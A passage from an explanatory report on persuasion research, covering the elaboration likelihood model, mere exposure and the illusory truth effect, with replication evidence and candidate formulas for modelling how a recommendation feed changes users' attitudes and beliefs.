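Here b is the average attitude and e is elaboration, from 0 to 1. The argument score q is ½ for strong arguments and −½ for weak ones, and the source score s is ½ for the expert and −½ for the non-expert. A is the difference in attitude between strong and weak arguments at full elaboration, and C is the difference in attitude between the expert and the non-expert at zero elaboration.

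Fitting the equation to the four gaps in the exam experiment gives A = 1.26 and C = 0.96, with e at 0.88 for next year's exam and 0.27 for the exam in ten years. The match is not evidence for the equation, because the equation has four adjustable numbers and reproduces only four gaps. The numbers are also imprecise. Working back from the significance tests gives a change of 0.59 in the source gap between the two conditions, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.2.

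More importantly, the theory gives no way to estimate e for anyone else. It predicts that students will think more about next year's exam, but not that their e will be 0.88, and nobody knows what value to give a person scrolling through a feed. Replacing the school class with the Commission moves an attitude six times as far when e is 0.27 as when it is 0.88, so a penalty on that replacement would also vary sixfold.

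The equation also assumes that any attention a user pays to arguments comes at the expense of cues, which may not be true either. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, favoured Daniel Kahneman's elastic capacity model, in which a person's mental capacity can expand to meet demand. An involved reader could then attend closely to both the arguments and the author. Petty and Cacioppo wrote only that cues become "relatively" less important with more thought, which doesn't require the weights to add to 1. Giving each weight its own formula would fit that wording better, but it would add more numbers that nobody has measured.

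The designer must also decide what role a feature plays, which can matter as much as the weights. Students who hear weak arguments from the school class about an exam ten years away have an average attitude of −0.64. If the feed attributes the report to the Carnegie Commission instead and the name acts only as a cue, their average in the table is 0.25, a rise of 0.89. But if the impressive name also makes them listen as carefully as the students who faced the exam next year, they notice how weak the arguments are and their average is −0.38, a rise of only 0.26. With strong arguments, the name adds more if it also makes students listen carefully (0.76) than if it acts only as a cue (0.52). The theory allows for both roles, and researchers can usually tell which one applied only after the experiment, but the designer of a simulation has to choose in advance.

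### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo pretested arguments by asking people to think about them and list their thoughts. They called an argument strong if most of the thoughts were favourable and weak if most were unfavourable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes part of the theory true by definition, and compared testing that part to doing research to find out whether bachelors are unmarried. If thoughtful people don't find the strong arguments more persuasive, a researcher can always conclude that the arguments weren't strong after all.

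The objection applies mainly to people who think carefully. Experiments can still test whether strong arguments lose some of their advantage among people who think less, and whether a famous source matters more to them, because a pretest guarantees neither result. A designer could also pretest posts on one group of users to predict how another will respond. But pretesting shows only that one argument works better than another. It doesn't explain why, and it can't score an untested post.

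*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), a conference paper from the Netherlands, tried to score Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen exam arguments independently. It applied a checklist from argumentation theory, with questions such as whether a claimed effect could have another cause. About 90% of the answers for strong arguments were favourable, against 71% for weak ones. The strong arguments were better because they made it more probable that the exam would have the promised result, and because they promised results that students would want more, such as higher starting salaries.

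The same paper reports an experiment that varied only the first of these. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that an oral exam brings better grades, better teaching and higher salaries. In the weak version, the university with better grades had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, and the evidence for higher salaries came from a single hotel school. These flaws made no difference to students' attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam themselves, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts they listed mentioned a flaw. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as the one in Missouri.

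For a user model, this suggests scoring an argument separately on how probable it makes a benefit and how much the user wants it. A post that promises a wonderful night's sleep from magnesium, based on a bad study, would score low on probability and high on desirability. If the Nijmegen result holds up, many users will respond to the promise and overlook the bad study, even when they read with some care.

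### Need for cognition in the replications

The most thorough replications concern need for cognition. In a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition read strong or weak arguments for the comprehensive exam. The gap between the ratings of strong and weak arguments was much larger among the high scorers, who enjoyed thinking. The interaction had a partial η² of 0.17, so it explained 17% of the variance not explained by other factors in the analysis.

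*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment, along with nine other studies, at 20 universities in the United States and Canada. The 2,365 students rated strong arguments higher than weak ones by roughly 0.37 standard deviations (partial η² = 0.033), compared with about 2.4 in the original. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to this gap (p = 0.72).

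The replication differed from the original in ways that could have hidden an interaction. It measured need for cognition with six questions instead of 34, which made the measure less reliable (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Ebersole and colleagues replied that a sample this large should have revealed at least a weakened effect. They also found no interaction when they compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as the original had. They measured how people rated the arguments, not their attitudes to the exam, so the result bears only indirectly on a rule for attitude change.

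Petty and Cacioppo published a list of possible problems with the replication, and in 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of them. They found the interaction with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised protocol again produced the interaction (p < 0.001), but f², the variance the interaction explains divided by the variance left unexplained, was only 0.025. The equivalent figure for the 1983 experiment is about 0.20.

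The explanation for the earlier null result failed. If the revised protocol were better, it should have produced a reliably larger interaction than the Many Labs protocol, but the difference across the nine sites was not significant (p = 0.135). Luttrell and colleagues' estimates of both the interaction and their protocol's advantage fell outside the larger study's confidence intervals. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, omits this work, listing Many Labs 3 as the only replication and its outcome as "mixed".

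A designer can turn the f² of 0.025 into a slope. If half the participants read strong arguments, the gap in attitude between readers of strong and weak arguments grows by 2√0.025, or about 0.32 standard deviations, for each standard deviation of need for cognition, with a confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.47. A similar calculation for the 1983 experiment, adjusted because it used only the top and bottom thirds, gives about 0.8. The smaller slope is the best available estimate for any part of the theory, but it applies to one topic, and to use it a platform would need to know how much each user enjoys thinking.

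### Advertising and the wider record

Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis combined many experiments that varied both argument quality and elaboration. On average, argument quality made more difference when people were in a position to think, as the model predicts. This supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size, which publication bias may have inflated.

Petty and Cacioppo's own experiments agree well with each other. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students an advertisement for a disposable razor that gave strong or weak arguments and featured either famous athletes or ordinary citizens. On a nine-point scale, strong arguments raised attitudes more than weak ones did, by about 3.1 points among involved students and 0.9 among uninvolved ones. The effect of arguments on uninvolved students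 was thus 28% of the effect on involved ones, very close to the 30% in the exam experiment. The athletes raised attitudes by 1.1 points among uninvolved students but not among involved ones.

In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the razor experiment in 2015 with 673 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They replicated only three of 27 findings and suggested that people may process advertising differently in a digital world.

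Their data don't support such a broad conclusion, because several of the manipulations failed. The original arguments, such as the claim that the razor floats, no longer seemed persuasive, so Kerr and colleagues wrote new ones from manufacturers' websites. Participants in the United States and Australia rated the new strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones, so the experiments there couldn't show when argument quality matters. Only 36% of participants in those two countries recognized the celebrities, compared with 94% in 1983.

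In the United Kingdom the arguments did differ, and Kerr and colleagues report the opposite of the original pattern, with argument strength mattering only to uninvolved people. But they tested the two groups separately. The direct test of whether the groups differed was not significant (p = 0.11), so the British data are compatible with no difference between them.

Kerr and colleagues also recall that Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly, in a 1989 meta-analysis, were concerned that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo could produce results that fitted the theory. The nine-site study weakens that concern in the case of need for cognition, since an independent team found the interaction. It also suggests that the effect is much smaller than the original experiments indicated. No replication of comparable size exists for involvement or famous sources, the two factors in the weighted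 sum.

### A Bayesian alternative

In a Bayesian account, arguments and sources matter however much the reader thinks, and they multiply each other's effects. Suppose a reliable source reports what the evidence shows, while an unreliable one is equally likely to praise magnesium whether or not it works. If r is the probability that the source is reliable and p is the probability that its evidence points the right way, then:

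likelihood ratio = [r · p + (1 − r)/2] / [r · (1 − p) + (1 − r)/2]

Let p be 0.9 for a strong argument and 0.6 for a weak one. If a user starts with a belief of 0.50 and thinks the source is 90% likely to be reliable, the strong argument raises her belief to 0.86 and the weak one raises it to 0.59. If she thinks the source is only 10% likely to be reliable, the figures are 0.54 and 0.51. The strong argument therefore raises her belief by 27 percentage points more than the weak one when she trusts the source, but by only 3 points more when she distrusts it. In the weighted sum, this difference does not depend on the source.

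*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) reports a study in which 260 participants read about a woman choosing headphones, hiking shoes, a stock or a racehorse to bet on, while a man argued for one option. The stories varied the quality of his argument, his reliability, and whether the woman had the knowledge and motivation to think carefully. Participants then judged how likely she was to take his advice.

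Reliable speakers raised that probability by 0.26 on average, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.17. Strong arguments raised it by 0.11, while weak ones left it almost unchanged. Speaker reliability and argument strength both mattered whether or not the woman was a careful thinker, and adding her level of elaboration to the statistical model raised the variance explained only from 55% to 56%. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated strongly with the answers, and Madsen and Wong concluded that the results favour it.

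The test counts less against Petty and Cacioppo's theory than it seems to. The stories varied how carefully the woman was supposed to think, but the participants may have read every story with the same care. Their answers show how people expect others to be persuaded, which may differ from how persuasion works. Madsen and Wong also took the theory to predict that arguments matter only at high elaboration and sources only at low elaboration, a stricter claim than the one Petty and Cacioppo made. Finally, the stories described the speaker's reliability in two sentences, one about his honesty and one about his expertise, which may explain why reliability had the larger effect.

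One result suggests a way to combine the accounts. When the woman was a careful thinker, a strong argument had an advantage of 0.19 over a weak one if the speaker was reliable but only 0.08 if the speaker was unreliable, much as the Bayesian formula predicts. There was no such interaction when she was not a careful thinker. People may need to think hard to work out what a source's unreliability implies for the argument, and otherwise add together their impressions of the source and the argument. The evidence that the two cases differ is weak (p = 0.047).

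The exam experiment shows no sign that a source's expertise multiplies the effect of strong arguments. Among students who faced the exam next year, strong arguments gained 1.02 with the Carnegie Commission as the source and 1.19 with the school class. Perhaps students thought the class was inexpert but honest, so its statistics were still worth hearing, whereas Madsen and Wong's unreliable speakers meant to deceive. Students did judge the source by its arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Telling them that the source was expert made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. A user model with fixed scores for sources would not capture this effect of arguments on credibility. Over many posts, a feed could build up a source's credibility by giving it good arguments.

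### Whether thoughtful change lasts longer

Petty and Cacioppo also claim that attitudes formed by thinking about arguments last longer, resist attack better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from cues. Someone who weighs arguments keeps recalling what she already knows and connecting the new points to it, which should make the attitude easier to retrieve and defend. She may also feel more confident because she remembers having thought the issue through. The claim applies to changes that start out equal in size, so a large shift from a celebrity endorsement could still outlast a small one from a good argument.

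Some direct evidence supports the claim about duration. Chaiken found that opinion change lasted longer when it came from the content of a message than from liking the speaker. In a 1992 experiment by Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty, people high in need for cognition kept a new attitude toward a product longer than people low in it. Neither finding provides a decay rate that a designer could use over weeks or months, and neither has had a replication on the scale of Many Labs.

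The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In the 1983 razor experiment, attitudes correlated with the intention to buy at 0.59 among involved students and 0.36 among uninvolved ones. With about 75 students in each group, that difference is just short of significant on a standard two-sided test. Kerr and colleagues found almost equal correlations in the United Kingdom (0.45 and 0.44), while in Australia and the United States the correlation was higher among uninvolved people. An intention to buy also does not always lead to a purchase.

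If the claim about duration is right, an impact penalty would push a feed strongly toward persuading users with celebrity endorsements rather than sound arguments. Suppose an endorsement and an argument each shift a user's attitude by 0.5 points, and the shift halves every two days for the endorsement and every twenty for the argument (both half-lives are invented). A penalty equal to the remaining shift, applied once a day, would total 1.7 for the endorsement and 14.7 for the argument.

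Repetition removes some of this difference. Petty and Cacioppo note that advertisers can maintain a cue-based attitude by constantly reminding people of the cue. A feed that did this would be penalized for every day the shift lasted. A designer who also wants to exempt change caused by good arguments would need a standard for judging arguments other than whether they persuade, which a pretest can't provide.

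## Mere exposure and liking

Through the mere exposure effect, repetition can change an attitude even without an argument or cue. Suppose the magnesium user's feed shows the logo of an unfamiliar tablet brand in the corner of thirty videos. The videos contain no information about the brand, and nobody she admires endorses it. She may still like the logo better at the end of the month simply because she has seen it before.

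*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) defines mere exposure as exposure that only makes a thing available to a person's perception. This excludes learning about a thing's merits, as when a video explains that the tablets dissolve quickly, and conditioning, in which a thing takes on the appeal of whatever accompanies it. Zajonc noted that advertisers seldom rely on exposure alone, because they nearly always show a product next to something attractive. Repetition also makes claims seem truer, but that is a change in belief and doesn't apply to a logo, which contains no claim. A feed often combines mere exposure with all of these other effects, so an exposure term estimated from a platform's logs will probably include some of them.

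### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc began with correlations between how common something is and how much people like it. In 126 of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", the word that most students considered more favourable was also the more common one in print. Students' liking for seven vegetables had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the tonnage that American farmers grew. These correlations can't show whether exposure or liking came first, as Zajonc acknowledged, since farmers may grow more of what people already like.

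In one of Zajonc's experiments, 72 people saw and pronounced invented "Turkish" words for about two seconds at a time. Each word appeared 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, depending on the participant. Zajonc then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, including for words they had not seen. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The same held for eleven of twelve Chinese-style characters that people only looked at, and for nine of twelve yearbook photographs of men.

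Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 20 exposures added about as much as going from 1 to 2.

People can be curious about things they don't like. In a 1967 study that Zajonc cites, the words, characters and faces that people explored most tended to be the ones that others liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. A user may therefore tap on an unfamiliar post because it is new to them, and a behaviour rule that counts every tap as liking would miss this.

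### Wariness, ease and salience

Zajonc's explanation was that people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens. In a fourth experiment, he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at the nonsense words. The response shrank with each showing and levelled off after seven or eight. If liking grows because wariness fades, it should also level off, and the gain should be small for things people were never wary of.

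Later theories start from fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. Repetition makes a logo easier to take in, and people either enjoy the ease itself or mistake it for liking. If they mistake it for liking, the effect should be larger when they don't realize they have seen the logo before. The results of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* are a problem for this second explanation, because in all six experiments people's liking rose more when they mentally rehearsed the repeated items.

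Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, proposed that a frequently shown item stands out from its competitors. They showed 100 Americans characters, words and pieces of abstract art nine times, three times or not at all. Average liking, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.30, 0.05 and −0.28 respectively. Participants' ratings of how much an item stood out explained more of the rise in liking than their ratings of ease or unease did. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting and liking an item could make it seem to stand out.

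In their second, more informative experiment, they asked 105 people to press a key whenever one assigned item appeared. People liked that item much more than the rest (0.69 against 0.04), while the number of showings had no significant effect on liking. Mrkva and Van Boven concede that finding a target may be rewarding in itself. But in their last experiment, making an item stand out with a different shade of grey also increased liking.

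The explanations lead to different update rules because wariness and ease depend on how often a user has seen the item, while salience depends on what else she has seen.

### How large the effect is

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a d of about 0.54. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.8 points. The gap between nine showings and none in Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment was smaller, at 0.58 points. Bornstein also found that the effect varied with the kind of item, its complexity, the length of each exposure, the age of the participants and the delay before they rated the items. A designer therefore can't assume that the average applies to a particular feed.

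Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles to show how liking changes as exposures accumulate. The typical curve was an inverted U, in which liking rises, peaks and then falls. This shape appeared for all kinds of visual item but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, so the finding does not cover many short videos, which run between those lengths. It also depended on people giving their ratings after the whole series of exposures. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing theory accounts for all these results.

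Sguerra and colleagues, in their work on music streaming, point out that the fitted curve for sounds was a U. They also cite a review of more than a century of music research in which 50 of 57 studies were compatible with an inverted U or a segment of one. A segment can simply rise or fall, so many of those studies may not have observed a peak. The evidence on sound is too contradictory for a designer to reuse a curve derived from images.

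### Failures with faces and unrecognized items

*Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues. In each, 50 younger and 50 older adults saw 24 faces varying numbers of times, then rated those faces and 24 new ones. Repetition did not increase liking in either age group, and every experiment produced substantial evidence against an effect. Participants did prefer younger faces, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect a preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone on the basis of a face alone. That could explain their result, but not why Zajonc's participants were willing to do so.

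The effect is also doubtful for things people don't know they have seen. In three experiments, Fox and Burns found no increase in liking for such items (*The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*). Stafford (2012) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people saw logos designed for products that never went on sale, and recognizing a logo strengthened the preference for it. A designer therefore can't assume that posts a user scrolls past without noticing have the full effect.

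### Frequent compared with what

When a slideshow shows one character 25 times and the others less often, people's liking for that character could depend on how many times it appeared or on how often it appeared relative to the others. Most experiments can't separate these two effects. In their third experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven showed some people a mixed slideshow, in which different items appeared nine times, three times or once, and showed others a uniform slideshow, in which the items appeared equally often.

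| Number of showings | Liking, mixed slideshow | Liking, uniform slideshow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Going from one showing to nine added 0.52 points when the items competed and 0.22 when they didn't. The difference between these gains was significant (p = 0.03), but the smaller gain was significant too, so the absolute number of showings still seems to have some effect.

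In a fourth experiment, 192 people saw certain items nine times, while the number of times the other items appeared varied. People liked the items they saw nine times more when the others appeared one and three times than when the others appeared 18 and 27 times. The absolute number of showings had no detectable effect of its own in this experiment.

In his meta-analysis, Bornstein found a moderate effect of exposure on liking when experiments mixed several items in one series and no significant effect when a series repeated a single item, as the salience theory predicts. In their meta-analysis, however, Montoya and colleagues found inverted-U curves for both kinds of series.

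If relative exposure matters most, showing every brand in a feed twice as often will change attitudes little, although a rule that counts showings predicts that users will like every brand more. Showing one brand more often could also make the others less appealing, even if they appear as often as before. A designer could replace the count with the item's share of recent showings, but other relative measures, such as the item's rank by exposure, fit the experimental results equally well.

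### The product images

The figures of 0.2 and 0.03 points per exposure are based on an advertising-style experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) in *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*. They invented plausible products that nobody could have seen before and varied how often people saw each one. Attractiveness rose linearly with the number of exposures. Curmei and colleagues cite the paper's first experiment and attribute the smaller slope to "conspicuous" displays that drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. But the original paper reports the invented products in its second study, and describes the conspicuous setting as one that stressed the importance of the product's appearance.

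The correction affects the choice between the two slopes. An advertisement that invites the user to admire a bottle's design would get the smaller slope, even if she knows the brand well, while a bottle in the background of a cooking video would get the larger one. But Mrkva and Van Boven found that attention increased liking when people only had to spot an item. Perhaps looking out for something makes people like it more, while judging its design gives them reasons to resist.

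Neither slope can stay constant over many exposures. At 0.2 points per exposure, a rating would rise from the bottom of the seven-point scale to the top in thirty exposures.

### Three rules fitted to the same experiment

Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment gives a gain of 0.33 points after three showings and 0.58 after nine, compared with items people had not seen. Three simple rules fit these figures well, where n is the number of showings:

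- **Constant fraction:** gain = 0.67 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ)
- **Logarithm:** gain = 0.25 · ln(1 + n)
- **Quadratic:** gain = 0.133n − 0.0076n²

The constant-fraction rule moves liking a fifth of the remaining distance toward a ceiling at each showing, much like the linear rule of Curmei and colleagues. The logarithm follows Zajonc and has no ceiling. The quadratic peaks at about nine showings. But Mrkva and Van Boven cite Montoya and colleagues as finding that liking keeps rising up to about 60 showings in experiments like theirs, so the table also includes a quadratic that peaks at 60 and matches only the gain after nine showings.

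| Rule | 1 showing | 5 showings | 20 showings | 50 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Logarithm | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Quadratic | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.38 | −12.3 |
| Quadratic with peak at 60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 2.03 |

The first three rules differ by less than 0.05 points up to five showings, so it would be hard to distinguish them in an experiment with only a few showings. By fifty showings, the ordinary quadratic predicts a fall of 12 points on a scale only six points long. Moving its peak to 60 avoids this but makes the predicted early gain too small, at 0.20 after three showings instead of 0.33.

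A penalty at each step depends on how much one more showing adds, and the rules differ even more on that amount. The twentieth showing adds 0.002 points under the constant-fraction rule, 0.012 under the logarithm and 0.047 under the quadratic that peaks at 60. Under the ordinary quadratic, it subtracts 0.16 points.

The inverted U in the meta-analysis is better evidence that gains in liking slow down than that liking eventually drops. Montoya and colleagues fitted a quadratic to each set of ratings, and a quadratic will bend downwards to fit any curve that rises quickly and then slows. If liking followed a pure logarithm, which never falls, a quadratic fitted at the six frequencies Zajonc used, from 0 to 25, would still peak at about 20.

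Other evidence suggests that liking does drop under heavy repetition. Listeners to new songs became less likely to play them after about twelve exposures. *CIRS* (2022) measured the satisfaction of 7,176 users of a video platform by the share of each video they watched and the time they spent in its comments. Both measures fell when the platform had recently recommended more similar videos, and when less time had passed since the last one. This pattern fits Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory, in which growing familiarity increases liking while tedium reduces it, although the users were not in a controlled experiment.

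A rule with two terms could implement that theory. The constant-fraction rule would represent the gain from familiarity, and a separate tedium term would grow with recent showings and fade with rest. A quadratic in the lifetime total can't do this, because it treats fifty showings in a day the same as fifty in a decade. The data would also allow a logarithm for the first term, but the constant-fraction rule is safer because its ceiling limits the error if the fit is wrong. Neither formula specifies how long the gain lasts, a question Zajonc left open.

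### Items a user already dislikes

Another problem with the constant-fraction rule is that it predicts the largest gains for the items a user likes least. With a ceiling of 1 and a step of 0.1, a showing raises a rating of −2 by 0.3 and a rating of 0 by 0.1. But Mrkva and Van Boven cite earlier studies in which exposure increased liking more for neutral and positive items than for negative ones.

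Their explanation is that exposure has two effects, making people like an item more and making their evaluation more extreme. Suppose a series of showings adds 0.3 to every attitude and moves it 10% further from neutral:

new attitude = 1.1 · old attitude + 0.3

An attitude of 2 then rises to 2.5, while an attitude of −2 rises only to −1.9. If the stretch were 20%, the attitude of −2 would fall to −2.1, and repetition would make the user dislike the item more. In their first experiment, average distance from neutral grew from 1.02 for unseen items to 1.18 after nine showings. But those items were initially neutral, so the figures don't show how repetition affects items a user detests. For such items, the exposure term should start at zero and be allowed to become positive or negative.

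This equation has the same form as Jiang and colleagues' linear model with a positive k, so applying it at every showing would make attitudes grow without limit. A designer who adopts it also needs to cap the attitude values.

### Political and moral content

Characters, invented words and unused logos have the advantage of being new to everyone, which political content rarely is. When two other researchers repeated familiar English words and found no effect on how people rated the words' meaning, Zajonc replied that he would expect none, because people had already seen the words thousands of times and a few more showings would add almost nothing.

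Under the logarithmic rule, thirty showings of an unknown candidate's name would add 0.86 points to a voter's liking for it. If she had already seen the name a thousand times, thirty more showings would add less than 0.01. Exposure could therefore matter for newcomers and new slogans but have almost no effect on attitudes to a sitting president or to abortion. Zajonc's reply also limits the theory, because it means the effect need not appear for most things people argue about.

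Mrkva and Van Boven's fourth experiment included ordinary English words with strong meanings, such as "triumph" and "bankrupt", but their main result pools these with Chinese characters and Turkish words, and none of the words takes a side in a dispute. A post about abortion takes a side, and it usually comes with an argument, a source and a reminder of which group holds the view. Repeating it gives a reader more chances to think about the argument or object to it, so this is more than mere exposure. She may also come to like a slogan without coming to like the policy behind it. A designer could reasonably apply a small exposure term to an unfamiliar candidate's name or logo, but these experiments don't show how large the term should be for a user's position on a moral question.

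## Repetition and perceived truth

Repeating a slogan can make people believe it as well as like it. Psychologists call the change in belief the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported it in 1977, after asking people in three sessions, weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Some statements were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Half of the statements in the second and third sessions were repeats. Ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones.

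In most experiments since then, participants first read the statements for a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. A few minutes to several weeks later, they rate the truth of these statements and some new ones. A statement that is old for some participants is new for others, so differences between the statements can't explain the result.

The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together. People also rate statements as truer when the print is easier to read, even without repetition. When researchers taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, the effect reversed. Ease of processing may also explain the mere exposure effect.

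Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed that people judge a statement by how well its parts fit together in memory. When someone reads that magnesium helps people sleep, "magnesium" becomes linked with "sleep", and the link is already there at the next reading. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a well-connected statement should also be easier to process. Both explanations predict that rewording a claim won't prevent the effect, and Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrases worked less well than exact repeats. A penalty should therefore count every time a user has met a claim, across all the posts that make it.

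### What the meta-analyses found

Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 across 31,184 participants. This is the effect of a single earlier showing, because they excluded experiments that showed statements several times before the test. The effect depended heavily on what people saw and did during that showing.

| Feature of the first showing | g | 95% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
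| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| People judged truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Statement marked false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
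| Statement not marked | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Statement marked true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

These are simple averages, and the groups of studies differ in other ways. After adjustment for the other features, the gap between headlines and standard statements was only just significant (p = 0.038), while judging truth at first exposure still clearly reduced the effect. Judging truth may lead people to consult what they know instead of relying on how easy a statement is to process. The protection seems to wear off after about two days, so a feed that asked users to check a claim once would protect them only briefly.

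General warnings that some statements were false did not detectably change the effect of repetition on perceived truth. Marking particular statements as false reversed the effect, so people later rated those statements as less true than new ones. In an exploratory breakdown, the effect fell most when researchers told people after the exposure phase which statements were false, and it also fell when an unreliable source made the statement. Labels such as "disputed by fact-checkers" had no reliable effect, but that result rests on only five estimates. Marking a claim as false gives people evidence against it, so the reversal doesn't show that repetition itself lowers belief. In a user model, the mark belongs in the likelihood ratio, separate from the term for repetition.

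Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effect on headlines. Misinformation studies often use headlines that are not especially ambiguous, and the look of social media may make readers more careful. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, provide evidence against the second reason. Their 165 participants read plain statements and later judged them, along with new ones, inside mock Instagram posts. In the fitted model, a typical participant judged 54% of new statements and 89% of repeated ones to be true. Showing the number of likes did not change this gap. The statements were so obscure that participants could not tell true from false, which probably helps explain the large effect.

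Alice Dechêne and colleagues published the previous meta-analysis in 2010, covering 51 studies up to 2006. Their averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the method. The 0.39 average, which is close to the new estimate, comes from studies that compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. The average was 0.53 for comparisons between old and new statements, the only kind Ye and colleagues used, so the estimate has fallen by about 30%. Some of the fall comes from the correction for publication bias, and some may come from newer studies with headlines or early truth judgements.

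The bias correction behind the new average works less well when effects vary as much as they do here. Many papers also omitted statistics needed for the calculation, including the standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects. Depending on the values Ye and colleagues filled in, the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

The Truth Effect Database avoids the problem of missing statistics because it stores individual answers, which anyone can download. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) describes a first version with 808,231 trials from 12,249 people in 59 studies, all by researchers who had shared their data. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.08, or 0.4 to 0.5 points on a six-point scale. This direct figure is useful because converting g to points depends on which standard deviation is used. The result is 0.56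 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, roughly the spread of single answers, but only 0.26 points with one of 0.7, roughly the spread of participants' average ratings.

In studies with true-or-false answers, repetition raised the log odds of answering "true" by 0.63. This figure measures answers rather than degrees of belief, so it does not directly give k, the amount that one repeat adds to a user's log odds. For example, if everyone's belief moved only from 0.49 to 0.51, every answer could change from "false" to "true".

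### How belief grows with more repetition

Two research teams have measured the curve over many showings. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed trivia statements up to 9 times to 51 people and up to 27 times to another 57. A week later, the participants rated these and new statements on a six-point scale. Ratings followed the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself, which suggests the rule:

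rated truth = a + b · ln(1 + n)

Here n is the number of earlier showings, a is the rating of a new statement and b sets how fast ratings rise. Fitting the rule to the average ratings gives a = 3.9 and b = 0.34 in the first experiment, and a = 3.8 and b = 0.33 in the second.

Fazio, Pillai and Patel ran the experiment outside the laboratory in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*. They texted trivia statements to 435 Americans five times a day for 15 days and asked how interesting each one was. In a final survey, participants rated the truth of statements they were seeing for the first, second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth time. Each doubling of the number of times a statement was seen raised its truth rating by 0.25 points on a six-point scale, for true and false statements alike. (The paper's text describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, but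 its coding of the variable makes it the gain per doubling.) In the rule above, this corresponds to a = 3.8 and b = 0.36, very close to Hassan and Barber's values.

With b at 0.35, the first showing of the magnesium claim adds 0.24 points to a later rating, the tenth adds 0.03 and the thirtieth adds 0.01. All thirty together add 1.2 points.

The values of b agree closely, but there is a problem with the shape of the curve. Hassan and Barber compared the logarithm only with a straight line. The table compares the results of their second experiment with the fitted logarithm and with a rule that levels off, 3.64 + 1.15 · (1 − 0.46ⁿ).

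| Earlier showings | Observed rating | Logarithm | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 4.07 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 4.79 |
| 18 | 4.72 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 4.95 | 4.79 |

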